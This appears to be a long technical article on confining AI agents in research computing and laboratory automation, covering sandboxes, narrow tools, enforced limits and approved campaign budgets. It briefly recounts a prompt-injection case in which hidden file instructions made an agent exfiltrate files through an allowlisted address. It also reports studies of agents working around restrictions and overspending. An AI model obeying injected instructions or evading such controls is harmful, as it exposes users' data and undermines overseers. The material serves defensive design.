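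The larger gap is that users can install their own copy of an agent. USC CARC acknowledges that a firm boundary across the cluster would also need controls on the network and on credentials. For much the same reason, Purdue RCAC stopped distributing harness settings and now provides only context files, leaving users to set the permissions themselves. The example context file in Lentner's talk lists three rules for agents: scratch files are deleted after 30 days, every job needs a time limit, and heavy work must stay off login nodes.

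Other facilities have made the same choice as USC. *USATLAS Face-to-Face · Throughput Computing Week 2026* (2026), a talk about a computing facility for particle physicists, describes system-wide settings that include a list of safe commands and apply to any harness that reads them.

*Admin Hardening Options* distinguishes "self-serve" protections, which help people who follow the recommended setup, from "admin-enforced" ones, which neither the user nor the agent can avoid. USC's layer is admin-enforced inside the supported software but self-serve on the cluster as a whole. It still seems worth having, because most accidents probably involve people who would willingly use the version their center provides, though it is a poor defense against anyone determined to avoid it.

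### Where agents may run

Centers disagree about whether agents belong on login nodes. Clemson RCD's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* forbids running them there and requires users of Clemson University's Palmetto cluster to start an agent on a compute node, inside a Slurm allocation. In the guide's example, the allocation has four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory for two hours. If the agent starts too large a task, it can use only the resources the researcher requested, and it stops when the time runs out.

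NERSC lets users start agents on login nodes and run small programs there, provided that long or demanding work runs elsewhere. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Negishi* also permits agents on login nodes but requires substantial computation to go through Slurm with an explicit time limit. Stanford's guide to coding agents on its Sherlock cluster recommends against running them on login nodes because they can use a lot of memory and processor time.

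Clemson's rule protects other users better, but it uses the researcher's core-hours even when the agent is idle. Two hours on four cores uses eight core-hours, even if the agent spends most of that time waiting for its model or for a reply from the user. An agent on a login node can wait for a job overnight without holding any compute nodes. The allocation limits only computing resources, so the agent has the same access to files on a compute node as on a login node. Clemson's rule therefore complements a file sandbox but can't replace it.

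A third arrangement is to run the agent on the researcher's own computer and let it send commands to the cluster over SSH. Purdue offers this, but NERSC warns that such an agent looks exactly like its user and isn't subject to the safeguards NERSC has started to put on its systems. NERSC recommends desktop apps that run the agent on Perlmutter and use the researcher's computer only as a display.

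Some administrators are still deciding what to do. Peter Clapham of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics center in England, asked the Beowulf mailing list, a forum for people who build and run computing clusters, how others were handling the risk. After a few replies to his thread, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, Clapham (2026) concluded that the community seemed split between providing completely separate access, refusing agents, and going ahead with "hope as a strategy."

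Sayed (2026), who replied in the thread, favors separation. Sayed's site keeps a backup of all critical and clinical data on storage that no agent can reach, and lets agents "run amok" on the rest. It also limits how many processes or agents they can start and how long they can run. This plan allows for some accidents while making sure the important data survives them.

Dag (2026), another participant, usually gives the agent read-only access for troubleshooting and sometimes a limited ability to submit jobs. For anything bigger, the agent writes a script, which Dag checks and runs personally. Dag was "kinda terrified" of what less careful users might do, and named lost data and leaks to model providers as the main risks. The thread covers only a handful of people's experience, but it shows how much practices varied in May 2026.

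### What confinement costs

Limits also make agents less successful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each task. At the first level, the agents had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. At the second, they lost the administrator rights. At the third and strictest, most of the file system was also read-only, and the agents could reach only 205 internet domains and the provider of their own model.

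At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the restrictions ruled out. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Most of that last decline came from losing administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. Researchers on a shared cluster don't have those rights anyway, so adding the file and network limits might lower success there by something closer to the remaining 1.8 points. Cluster work does differ from these tasks, however.

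The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked at the strictest level. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 70% to 55%, while on the other 50 they did almost as well as before. A center can therefore find likely problems by running its common workflows in the sandbox before any agent does, and fix whatever breaks.

The agents rarely gave up. They ran out of time or finished with wrong answers, often after building a substitute for something they couldn't reach, such as compiling a tool from source. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, and attempts that hit the network limit hit it about 10 times on average. An agent that knew the restrictions in advance, from a file like USC's, might waste less effort. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, so their results don't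 show how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

### What the agent can still do

Even a strict sandbox has to let the harness contact the model, so whatever the agent reads can still go to the provider unless the model runs locally. A network allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the provider has to be on it. It helps to limit what the agent can read, as LLNL does.

A permitted address can also have uses that nobody intended. An outside party showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make its Cowork agent send a user's files to someone else's account through an approved Anthropic address. Anthropic closed that route and now thinks of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. For example, a laboratory that permits access to a code-hosting site also permits uploads to it.

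An agent needs to change files in its workspace to be useful, so it can damage anything there. Having it work on copies, saving versions and keeping backups out of its reach make that damage recoverable. Some work doesn't require deleting files. Anthropic's Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them, though it can still overwrite them.

Jobs that an agent submits to a cluster are the hardest problem for computing centers. A sandbox's limits also apply to any program started from inside it, but the scheduler, Slurm, starts jobs itself, usually on another machine. The job therefore runs with the user's ordinary permissions unless someone has set it up differently. Charles University in Prague avoids this problem by making users choose between a version of the agent with a sandbox and one with tools for submitting jobs to its Chimera cluster,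 because the sandbox blocks the outside programs those tools need (*Claude Science SANDBOX on Chimera*).

A better solution is to sandbox the job as well. The software described in *Admin Hardening Options* keeps the agent from contacting Slurm directly. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each submission and makes the job run under similar limits. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre also lets its users restrict the jobs that agents submit. With this setup, an agent could repair and resubmit a failed simulation at 1 a.m. without gaining access to the rest of the account.

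The chromatography agent's harness runs on the laboratory's workstation, so a sandbox there would not cover the commands it sends to the cluster over SSH. For the analysis, the researcher could run a second agent in a sandbox on the cluster, in a directory that contains copies of the 24 result files. Neither sandbox would limit the injections. The first agent has to be able to contact the chromatograph's tool server, and the operating system would treat a request to inject 5 microliters from the right vial the same as a request to inject 20 from a colleague's.

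## The case for narrow tools and limits built into the equipment

The chromatograph's own tool server can refuse the second of those requests because each request it receives includes a vial number and a volume. Staff at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source want limits on physical equipment enforced at this level and below it. Du and colleagues treat an agent that controls an instrument as a fallible operator and never as the safety controller, which has to stop bad decisions every time. A language model may misread or misapply a written rule, so prompts can describe the limits, but something other than the model has to enforce them.

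These limits include how far and how fast a motor may travel, how long the beam may strike a sample, how many commands may arrive per minute and which combinations of settings are never allowed. Together they define the operating envelope, the range of values within which the equipment may run. The system should fail closed on requests outside it, refusing an action when a check fails or can't be completed. Du and colleagues base this advice on agents that already work at several beamlines, but don't count refused commands or avoided accidents.

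### One tool instead of many commands

To take an X-ray image with separate commands, an agent has to move two motors into position, open the shutter, start the detector, close the shutter and save the data. The model chooses each command separately, so it can skip a step, repeat one or send a wrong value. If it got each of the six commands right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, about six images in every hundred would involve a mistake.

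The single "acquire image" tool described earlier avoids this because ordinary program code carries out the steps in the same order every time. The agent can still choose the wrong place to look, but it can't leave the shutter open, provided the tool's code closes it even after an error.

A session at Argonne's hard X-ray nanoprobe shows how little a model has to control when its tools are narrow. A user asked for a fine scan around the center of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent fitted a straight line to the boundary, calculated its center and called the fine-scan tool once with those coordinates. A scientist can quickly check the two coordinates against the image, and a program can check that they are within the motors' range.

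A single tool can also prevent harm from steps an agent leaves out, such as the chromatography agent's final wash. A "measure batch" tool could inject the samples and then wash the column, even if the agent's session had crashed in the meantime.

A narrow tool is less flexible than separate commands because it does only what its author anticipated. A researcher who wants a scan to follow a spiral, or to pause halfway while the sample cools, needs a new tool or the separate commands, which stay available for diagnosis and setup. Du and colleagues put longer procedures, such as focusing the X-ray optics, into skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads when needed. A skill may include a script, but it must use the same controlled tools as the agent and may not open its own connection to the control system.

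### From the agent's tools down to the motor

Du and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because each one has gaps. The detector described earlier, which hits the sample holder beyond 180 millimeters unless the holder is retracted, is a useful test case.

The top layer limits which tools an agent has. APEXA, an Argonne assistant for a technique that maps the crystal grains inside a material, has 60 tools on three tool servers. A simple program uses keywords to send each request to one of five specialist agents, for calibration, analysis, knowledge, motors or visualization. Each specialist has only the tools for its own work, so the motor specialist can't overwrite files or start long analyses. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter for drug discovery, which prevents a literature-search agent from starting compute-heavy simulations of how molecules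 bind to proteins. Mozi also has a permissive mode for debugging that gives every agent all the tools, so the filter protects only when that mode is off.

Dividing tools by role prevents an agent from taking the wrong kind of action but not from entering a wrong value. The motor specialist could still send the detector to 250 millimeters with the holder in the way. A check in the tool's code catches this by comparing the requested position with the limit and the holder's sensor reading. Such limits can adapt to the experiment. At another Argonne beamline, software finds the edge of the sample in live camera images and confines the scan to that area.

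Code inside a tool checks only the calls that go through that tool. An agent that can write and run Python could send a new position straight to a motor's process variable, unless a sandbox such as Bubblewrap cut it off from the control network. Du and colleagues suggest a dedicated EPICS gateway, a program that stands between the agent's computer and the control system. It would let the agent read a named set of process variables and write only to those that staff have listed for a particular workflow. These limits would apply to every program on that computer, including any the agent wrote, and changing the agent's code could not remove them. The gateway could also log and slow the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's. It works only if the agent's computer has no other route to the equipment.

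The gateway controls what the agent may write to, but a permitted write can still arrive in the middle of a colleague's scan. A shared lock prevents this by letting only its current holder change the instrument, while other requests wait or fail. The lock should record who holds it and what it covers, expire safely if the holder crashes, and let an operator take it back. It has to sit at a point that agents, graphical programs, notebooks and scripts all pass through, because a check in the harness covers only one agent's session. The accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source already has something similar: certain process variables show that one automated process is changing the hardware and prevent another from starting.

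Whoever holds the lock, including a tired scientist, can still send a dangerous command. Firmware, the software inside a device's controller, can block any command that would drive the detector into the holder. An interlock can cut the motor's power if the detector gets too close. These limits are the hardest to bypass, but they have to suit every experiment on the instrument, so they are often too wide to protect a particular sample. An exposure that leaves a piece of metal unharmed might destroy a protein crystal, so the narrower limit has to be built into the tool.

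Firmware and interlocks also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw and installed a sensor or switch for. Operator override is the only layer that can deal with a completely unexpected problem, as long as somebody is watching and reacts quickly enough. For example, a person in the control room may notice a cable about to snag and stop the agent.

Some machines can't have all these layers. The Advanced Photon Source, an accelerator facility, has a single control system with a few million channels and no natural division into instruments, so staff can't easily confine an agent to one part of it. The facility uses Osprey, a platform for running agents on accelerators, and most of the agents' work there is read-only. Where Osprey permits writing, it checks each command against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. For now, agents change settings only during well-defined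 measurements, such as running an existing routine to measure the quality of the electron beam. Osprey doesn't yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues report that this hasn't mattered in practice while write access is so limited, but they expect to need arbitration as more agents run at once.

### How BAIT MCP refuses a write during a scan

BAIT MCP, a tool server for Argonne's beamlines, partly limits what an agent can do, with little extra work, by using software the beamlines already run. Dozens of beamlines describe their devices and plans in the same standard format, so one server can work with all of them. BAIT MCP passes each request to the Bluesky Queue Server, which queues plans and runs them one at a time. BAIT MCP has no direct connection to the hardware.

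Suppose a two-hour scan is running and an agent wants to check a temperature and then move a motor.

1. The agent asks for the temperature. BAIT MCP submits the read as a background task, which doesn't compete with the scan, and the agent gets its answer.
2. The agent asks to move the motor. BAIT MCP submits the write in the foreground, where it needs the same slot that the scan is using.
3. The slot holds only one operation, so the Queue Server refuses the write. The agent gets a reply that marks the call as failed and gives the reason.
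4. When the scan ends, the slot is free and the same request would succeed.

The refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on a rule about this particular motor. Du and colleagues describe two limits. The first is that the Queue Server can refuse only commands sent through it. A colleague at another terminal can still move the motor mid-scan with *caput*, the standard EPICS command for writing a value, and so can another program. BAIT MCP relies on the Queue Server being the instrument's only controller. A lock in the control system itself would make that unnecessary.

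The second limit is that BAIT MCP has no human approval step. Its tools for setting a device and for running a plan immediately both move the hardware as soon as the agent calls them. The designers deliberately left approval to the harness, because the operator works there and because separate approval rules in every tool server would soon become inconsistent. If the harness has no approval step either, equipment will move without any review.

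The slot also controls only timing. Once the instrument is idle, a request to move the detector into the sample holder goes through unless a lower layer stops it. The tool for setting a device is broad, since it can change any device the user's group is allowed to see. A facility that follows Du and colleagues' general advice would give routine agents the plans but not that tool.

### Checking the settings before each shot

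A fusion laboratory in China has tried a check on the values an agent proposes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, used an agent to tune ion sources, which produce the particle beams that heat the fuel in a fusion device called EXL-50U. To tune a source, someone chooses the settings, fires it, studies the recorded currents and voltages, and adjusts the settings for the next shot. In this system, a language model proposed the next settings, and separate code decided whether to send them.

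| Setting | Permitted range | Largest change per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration voltage | 5–45 kilovolts | 5 kilovolts |
| Filament voltage | 5–12 volts | 0.5 volts |
| Arc voltage | 70–130 volts | 5 volts |
| Gas flow | 100–700 standard cubic centimeters per minute | 50 |
| Suppression voltage | 0–3,200 volts | No separate limit; must be 4–10% of the acceleration voltage |

The permitted combinations form what mathematicians call a feasible set. If *a* is the proposed list of five settings and *C* is the feasible set for the next shot, the rule is

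**send *a* only if *a* ∈ *C***

A proposal belongs to *C* if every setting is within its range, none of the first four settings changes by more than its limit, the suppression voltage is the right fraction of the acceleration voltage, and the combination of settings lies outside regions where electrical breakdowns have happened. The set changes from shot to shot because the limits on changes apply relative to the last settings used.

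Suppose the last shot used 30 kilovolts. The agent proposes 36, which is within the range, but the code rejects it because the change is more than 5 kilovolts. The agent then proposes 35 kilovolts with a suppression voltage of 1,300 volts. The code rejects this too, because 1,300 volts is below 4% of 35 kilovolts, which is 1,400 volts. A third proposal of 34 kilovolts and 1,500 volts passes, as long as the other conditions hold. When a proposal violates a condition, the code rejects the whole proposal instead of adjusting it, and returns the violated condition to the agent. After three failures the system stops and calls the operator.

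The team fired 409 shots in this way on five ion sources, and 355 of them (86.8%) produced a beam. An operator watched throughout but didn't approve each shot. On the four sources with comparable records, the agent's shots succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for shots set up by people. The difference could be chance, and the two groups of shots came from different periods and had different goals. An agent restricted to small steps can probably do this job about as well as experienced operators.

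The experiment is much less informative about the check. Every configuration that Shi and colleagues compared included it, and they don't report how many proposals it rejected, so we can't tell how often the model proposed dangerous settings, if it did at all.

The check guarantees that the settings that reach the equipment satisfy the four conditions, whatever the model proposes. It can't guarantee a safe shot, because shots with identical settings can have different results, which no rule about settings alone could predict. Three consecutive shots with the same settings produced currents of 41.5, 0 and 33.7 amperes, probably because the electrode surfaces and the vacuum change between shots in ways that nobody can measure. Among 433 pairs of shots with identical settings, 44% differed in the quality of the result.

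The guarantee also doesn't cover a faulty sensor or a wrongly entered limit. One of the four conditions depends partly on the agent, which compiled the list of dangerous regions from past breakdowns. If the agent missed a region, the feasible set would be too large. The equipment's interlocks therefore keep the final authority to shut the source down.

### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

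Checking settings in advance suits an ion source because its settings stay fixed during a shot. The Toronto laboratory's software checks proposed measurements in a broadly similar way. A heated flask is harder to protect because its temperature keeps changing after the command. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, also covers this case.

The framework addresses the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", in which an agent's instructions are valid code but can still cause a collision, a toxic by-product or a reaction that overheats out of control. Chemistry laboratories contain heat, poisons and reactive substances, biology laboratories add infectious material, and physics laboratories add radiation and extreme conditions. Faulty equipment can also lead to mistakes, as when a broken sensor gives the agent false information about the experiment.

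*Safe-SDL* keeps a changing process within its limits with a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the edge of danger. The controller permits only commands that satisfy

**rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h***

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the process may approach the limit. If a flask must stay below 80°C, *h* can be 80 minus the temperature. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the flask may warm by up to 5°C per minute at 30°C, by 1°C at 70°C and by only 0.1°C at 79°C. If the agent asks for 3°C per minute at 70°C, the controller doesn't refuse. It applies the nearest permitted command, which is 1°C per minute.

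Correcting a command is better than refusing it when a process has to keep running, because leaving a reaction without any command might be dangerous too. It is worse when the setting is part of the measurement. A sample heated at a third of the intended speed may behave differently, and an agent that isn't told about the correction will misinterpret the result. A laboratory that corrects commands should always return and record the value it applied.

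The method also needs reliable sensors and a good model of the equipment. If a reaction produces heat that the model leaves out, the flask can exceed 80°C even though every command satisfied the rule.

For individual operations, *Safe-SDL* borrows from databases, where a transaction either finishes completely or has no effect. The system creates a request, reads the current state, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms that it worked. A failure at any stage aborts the operation and triggers a rollback. The simulation and test can catch a problem before anything moves. Once the equipment has moved, the comparison with databases fails, because no rollback can separate two chemicals that a robot has already mixed.

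*Safe-SDL* supports its design by analyzing existing systems and by citing language models' poor results on a laboratory-safety benchmark. Those results are a good reason not to rely on the model, but they don't show that its controls prevent accidents.

### Job templates and dry runs

A job script on a supercomputer can do anything its user can, so a bad script is the equivalent of a wrong motor position. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a software layer that gives the agent no shell, no direct use of the scheduler and no general access to files. A researcher writes a template for the job. In the paper's example for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, the template fixes the two-hour time limit, the project account and the software environment, and the agent fills in only the number of nodes, processes per node and threads. The software then submits the job, transfers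 the files and collects the results. The number of nodes still needs a cap, either in the tool or the queue.

A template can't prevent a job from being pointless, so LARA-HPC adds a dry run. BigDFT, a program that simulates the electrons in molecules and materials, has a mode in which it reads its input, sets up the calculation and estimates the memory it needs, then stops before the computationally demanding part. In one example, the dry run caught an error in an agent's script that was valid Python but assigned a hydrogen atom, which has only one electron, a magnetic state that requires at least two.

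The dry run can also find the right size for a job. A user wanted to simulate water on a titanium dioxide surface, a system of 291 atoms. With 32 processes on 8 nodes, each process would have needed 6,935 megabytes of memory, slightly more than the 6,656 available. With 40 processes on 10 nodes, each would have needed only 5,473. The agent found this out without submitting a job that would have waited in the queue and then crashed.

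*Magnolia* (2026) describes a computational chemistry agent whose rules require it to verify its input files before every submission. The submission tool doesn't include these checks, so an agent that doesn't run them itself can presumably still submit the job. Building the checks into the tool would prevent this.

Dawson and colleagues concluded that fixed tools were too restrictive for research, so the full version of LARA-HPC lets the model write new Python workflows and validates them before submission. This loses some of the protection that fixed tools provide. The validation covers the code's syntax, its use of BigDFT and the physics of the calculation, but a workflow could pass all of these checks and still delete a directory. The deletion might happen before any job was submitted, because the dry run executes the new code. Dawson and colleagues call a sandbox a critical requirement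 for such systems. They demonstrate LARA-HPC with worked examples but don't measure how often it succeeds.

### Checking the whole plan

Checking each call separately can miss a mismatch between calls. For example, the chromatography agent might plan to inject vials 1 to 24 and then analyze the results for vials 2 to 25. Every injection is permitted and every analysis request has a valid form, but the agent will not have measured vial 25.

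*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes schema-gated workflows to catch this kind of error. A schema describes what a valid request contains, in a form that software can check. Most tools have one for individual calls. In a schema-gated workflow, nothing runs until the entire plan passes, including the order of the steps and whether each step produces what the next one needs. In the paper's example, a search for new alloys, an agent loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and uses the model to suggest compositions. The system detects a missing column before it uses any computing time. The agent can discuss ideas freely with the researcher, but it can only propose plans, not run them.

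Other designs divide the work between the model and ordinary software differently. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model produces only a structured statement of what the researcher wants, and ordinary code builds the whole workflow from it. In *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026), the model attaches preconditions and expected effects to each action, and a separate program checks them before running the action.

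The evidence for checking whole plans is thin so far. Strickland and colleagues compared 20 existing systems, using language models to score them against a common set of criteria. They found only two that combined flexible conversation with strict control, and both check individual calls. They have designed a version that checks whole workflows but have not yet tested it. A valid plan can also be bad science, since checking it against a schema can confirm that a column exists but not that using it was sensible.

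### Whether narrow tools hold back exploratory work

One objection to narrow tools is that researchers often need to do something new, and a list of approved tools contains only what somebody has already thought of. Supporters of narrow tools largely accept this. Dawson and colleagues use the example of calculating the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. A researcher may want to change how the calculation treats the inner electrons, then try a different spin state, then add a test of numerical accuracy because the last result looked odd. Each change can require another tool. Strickland and colleagues admit that frontier research "may lack coverage precisely where flexibility matters most."

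The objection applies to less of science than it may seem, because much research rearranges familiar steps. One materials scientist whom Strickland and colleagues interviewed estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work combines known components with small variations. That is one person's estimate about one field, but the nanoprobe session supports the same conclusion. The agent had to choose where to look on an unfamiliar sample, but moving the motors and opening the shutter were familiar steps.

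A laboratory can combine open-ended analysis with narrow control of the equipment. An agent can try any analysis on a copy of the data inside a sandbox, where a bad idea wastes a few minutes. It has much less reason to invent new ways of moving a detector.

When an experiment needs a new tool, the agent can help write it. Strickland and colleagues suggest letting a model draft the tool's description from existing code, subject to the same automatic checks as a description written by a person. At Argonne, any skill that moves motors should get an extra level of review before agents use it. However, a visiting group may have only a few days at the beamline, so if approval takes a week, the group will leave before it can use the tool.

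Scientists need a faster option for such cases. Argonne is developing an assistant called AutoPILOT that can look up a beamline's devices and draft commands for it but can't run them. The user reviews each draft before it enters the queue. An agent could similarly draft commands for an unusual scan that no approved tool covers, and the scientist would decide whether to try them.

Bypassing the narrow tools for an experiment is much safer on an instrument that has good limits in its firmware and interlocks. Those limits stay in place, so a badly designed scan might spoil a sample but shouldn't drive the detector into the holder. If the tool's own code is the only thing preventing a collision, bypassing it puts the instrument at risk.

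## The case for approving a whole campaign within fixed limits

Limits built into the equipment can prevent a collision, but they don't limit how much of a sample or of the instrument's time an agent may use. An agent could still run a thousand injections, each performed correctly. In Toronto, Liu and colleagues have an expert researcher set these limits once, before the work starts, by approving a campaign that consists of an objective, a measurement method, a list of samples, an injection volume and a maximum number of injections. The agent then chooses and submits measurements within those limits without asking again.

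A chemist is well placed to decide whether an answer is worth 20 injections, but software is better at checking overnight whether the next request would exceed that limit.

### What one approval covers

The agent drafts the plan, including the wording of the objective, from the researcher's messages. A card in the chat shows the plan's wells, objective, budget and method, and the researcher approves or denies the plan. A separate switch, "Agent execution," controls whether the agent can act on its own, and the researcher can turn it off at any time.

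| When | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| At any time | Read the project's records and the instrument's status; draft plate layouts and injection forms; search the literature; analyze data; write results and notes |
| Only with execution enabled | Register a plate of samples; submit a single injection directly |
| Only in an approved campaign | Submit registered wells; record results; remeasure failed wells; close the campaign |
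| Never | Approve its own campaign; open projects its user can't; run an unregistered sample or a well outside the approved list; exceed the injection budget; bypass another session's claim on the instrument; delete records; alter the history of its tool calls |

The bans on deleting records and altering the history let the researcher reconstruct afterward what the agent did with its freedom, whereas the other bans protect the samples.

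### From a request to an injection

Suppose the agent decides to measure well C2 next.

1. The agent calls the tool for submitting a well. The agent process, on the laboratory's server, stops the call if it merely repeats an earlier one.
2. The submission check compares the request with the approved campaign. The campaign has to be active, C2 has to be on its list and not already in the queue, at least one injection has to remain, and the method has to be the approved one.
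3. The backend, which manages the laboratory's records, confirms that C2 is a registered sample and creates a record for the measurement.
4. The device service, a program on the instrument's own computer, lets only one session at a time claim the instrument. It also checks that the instrument is available, that its queue has room and that the method is on its own list of approved methods. Then it queues the injection.
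5. When the run ends, the device service uploads the data. Another program notices the new file and wakes the agent, which analyzes the result and chooses the next well.

A refusal at any stage returns a reason to the agent. Each new turn starts from the stored records, so the campaign can continue after a server restarts.

### The physical campaign

Liu and colleagues tried this on a search for the best oxidant for making an organic dye. Their plate had 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four doses each and four controls. People prepared the plate by hand. The instrument was a liquid chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, which helps identify molecules by their mass.

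The agent submitted 31 injections, 11 before the researcher approved the campaign and 20 under that approval. It worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign chat.

| Reason | Calls | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
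| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Competing submissions |
| Execution was disabled | 1 | An injection before the researcher allowed any |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

The agent adjusted after each refusal. When execution was disabled, for example, it posted its request in the chat for the researcher to review. Half of the refusals involved repeated calls or wells already in the queue, which fits the evidence that agents often repeat actions. But none of the 12 requests exceeded the budget, used an unapproved method or named a well outside the list. The campaign therefore tested the checks that prevent duplicates and collisions more than it tested the limits the researcher had approved.

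The agent found that potassium permanganate at the highest dose, in well E4, worked best, and two later analyses gave the same result. They support the rest of the agent's ranking less strongly. In one of them, the best wells of three other oxidant systems produced between 7.4% and 8.2% of E4's response, and these values are too close together to rank.

### How the budget changed the search

The physical campaign measured every well, so it couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when it can measure only a few. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the stored data. The agent, its tools and the submission checks stayed the same, but a simulator replaced the instrument and returned a well's data only after the agent selected it. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, completed 23 simulated campaigns under nine different budgets.

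| Injection budget | Campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that random choice includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 12 or more injections, it also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems. However, three successes out of three is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeded only 37% of the time would get the same result about one time in 20.

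Random choice is also easy to beat. A chemist who tried the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached E4 by the sixth injection at the latest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with fixed schedules or with Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares an agent with Bayesian optimization at mixing colors. The agent needed 52% fewer rounds to match one target and 32% fewer to match another. It matched a third within 11 rounds, while Bayesian optimization hadn't matched it after 48. So an agent can choose experiments well, at least on a small problem.

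The size of the budget seemed to change how the agent searched. Given 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and didn't measure E4 until its 21st injection, despite instructions to minimize injections. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget influences the search as well as limiting it, but only one campaign had this budget, so the difference may be due to chance.

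In a much larger experiment, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 5,835 times on small program repairs, using two open models. In the main comparison, enforcing a medium limit on tokens, the units of text a model processes, cut the share of tasks solved from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Telling the agent about the limit didn't help. Agents that knew the limit solved 57.9% of tasks, compared with 60.7% for agents given an irrelevant sentence of similar length. An agent choosing experiments may have more ways to save resources than one fixing a short program, but a laboratory shouldn't count on an agent to plan better because it knows its budget.

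### How many decisions people make

Approving every injection in Toronto would have required 31 decisions, and approving every tool call 465. The researchers made only a few decisions. They approved the campaign, enabled execution, extended the measurements to every well and asked for two failed wells to be rerun.

Reducing the wait for approval may matter more. If a researcher took ten minutes to answer each of the campaign's 20 requests, the instrument would sit idle for more than three hours. In larger campaigns, approving each action separately is impractical even for an attentive team. OpenAI describes a campaign in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that ran more than 36,000 reactions. Spending one minute reviewing each reaction would take more than 600 hours.

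One drawback of approving a whole campaign is that the researcher may not look again until it ends, whereas approving each injection would give them 31 chances to notice strange results. The single approval therefore deserves much more attention than a routine prompt. In particular, the researcher has to check that the agent's wording of the objective matches what they asked for.

### What failed and what nobody tested

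The most serious failure involved the injection budget. The researcher had approved 20 injections. Because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, someone later raised the limit to 30 by editing the campaign record directly, which bypassed the approval step. The campaign used only 20 injections, so the change did no damage, but it showed that any person or program able to edit the record could raise the limit without approval.

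The 11 injections before approval show another gap. The agent could submit single injections whenever execution was enabled, and those presumably didn't count toward a campaign not yet approved. A laboratory that copies the design should count every injection toward the same total, however the agent submits it.

Nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn during the campaign. The emergency stop should block new submissions and keep the agent from waking until a person releases it, while letting the current injection finish. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign that pauses for human review when something undesirable happens.

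Two wells ended without usable data, and the researcher asked for both to run again. The device service refused one request because someone was operating the instrument directly, and the log contains no further injection of the other well. The refusal was correct, but the agent didn't complete the work.

All of this evidence comes from one reaction, one instrument and one plate, and the replay used one model. The task was also fairly forgiving, since the agent only measured reactions that people had already prepared and stopped. The checks would not detect a chemical hazard if an agent chose which reactions to run.

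### What makes a good campaign limit

A good limit applies to whatever the work could use up or damage. Each Toronto injection used 0.2 microliters, a tiny part of what a well held, so the budget mainly protected the instrument's time. At the 15 minutes per injection that Liu and colleagues assumed in the replay, 20 injections take five hours. A limit on total injections does not protect individual samples, because the agent could use all 20 on one well. The chromatography agent described earlier therefore has a cap of two injections per vial.

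Some campaigns need several limits at once. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six, including limits on the number of irreversible effects, the computing cost and how many times one agent may pass work to another. The software around the agent tracks all six. The agent can't negotiate them, and they can only shrink when it passes work to another agent.

The right size for a campaign depends on the question. In the replay, 8 injections were enough to find the best condition, 12 were enough to rank the oxidants, and measuring every well took 28 plus any repeats. Researchers usually won't know these numbers in advance, so it makes sense to approve a small campaign and extend it if the early results justify more. That requires a quick, proper way to amend the limit, which Toronto's interface lacked.

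A budget should also come with conditions for stopping early. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five leading agents and found them consistently too optimistic. The agents kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user. A campaign could stop after three failed measurements in a row, or once it has answered its question.

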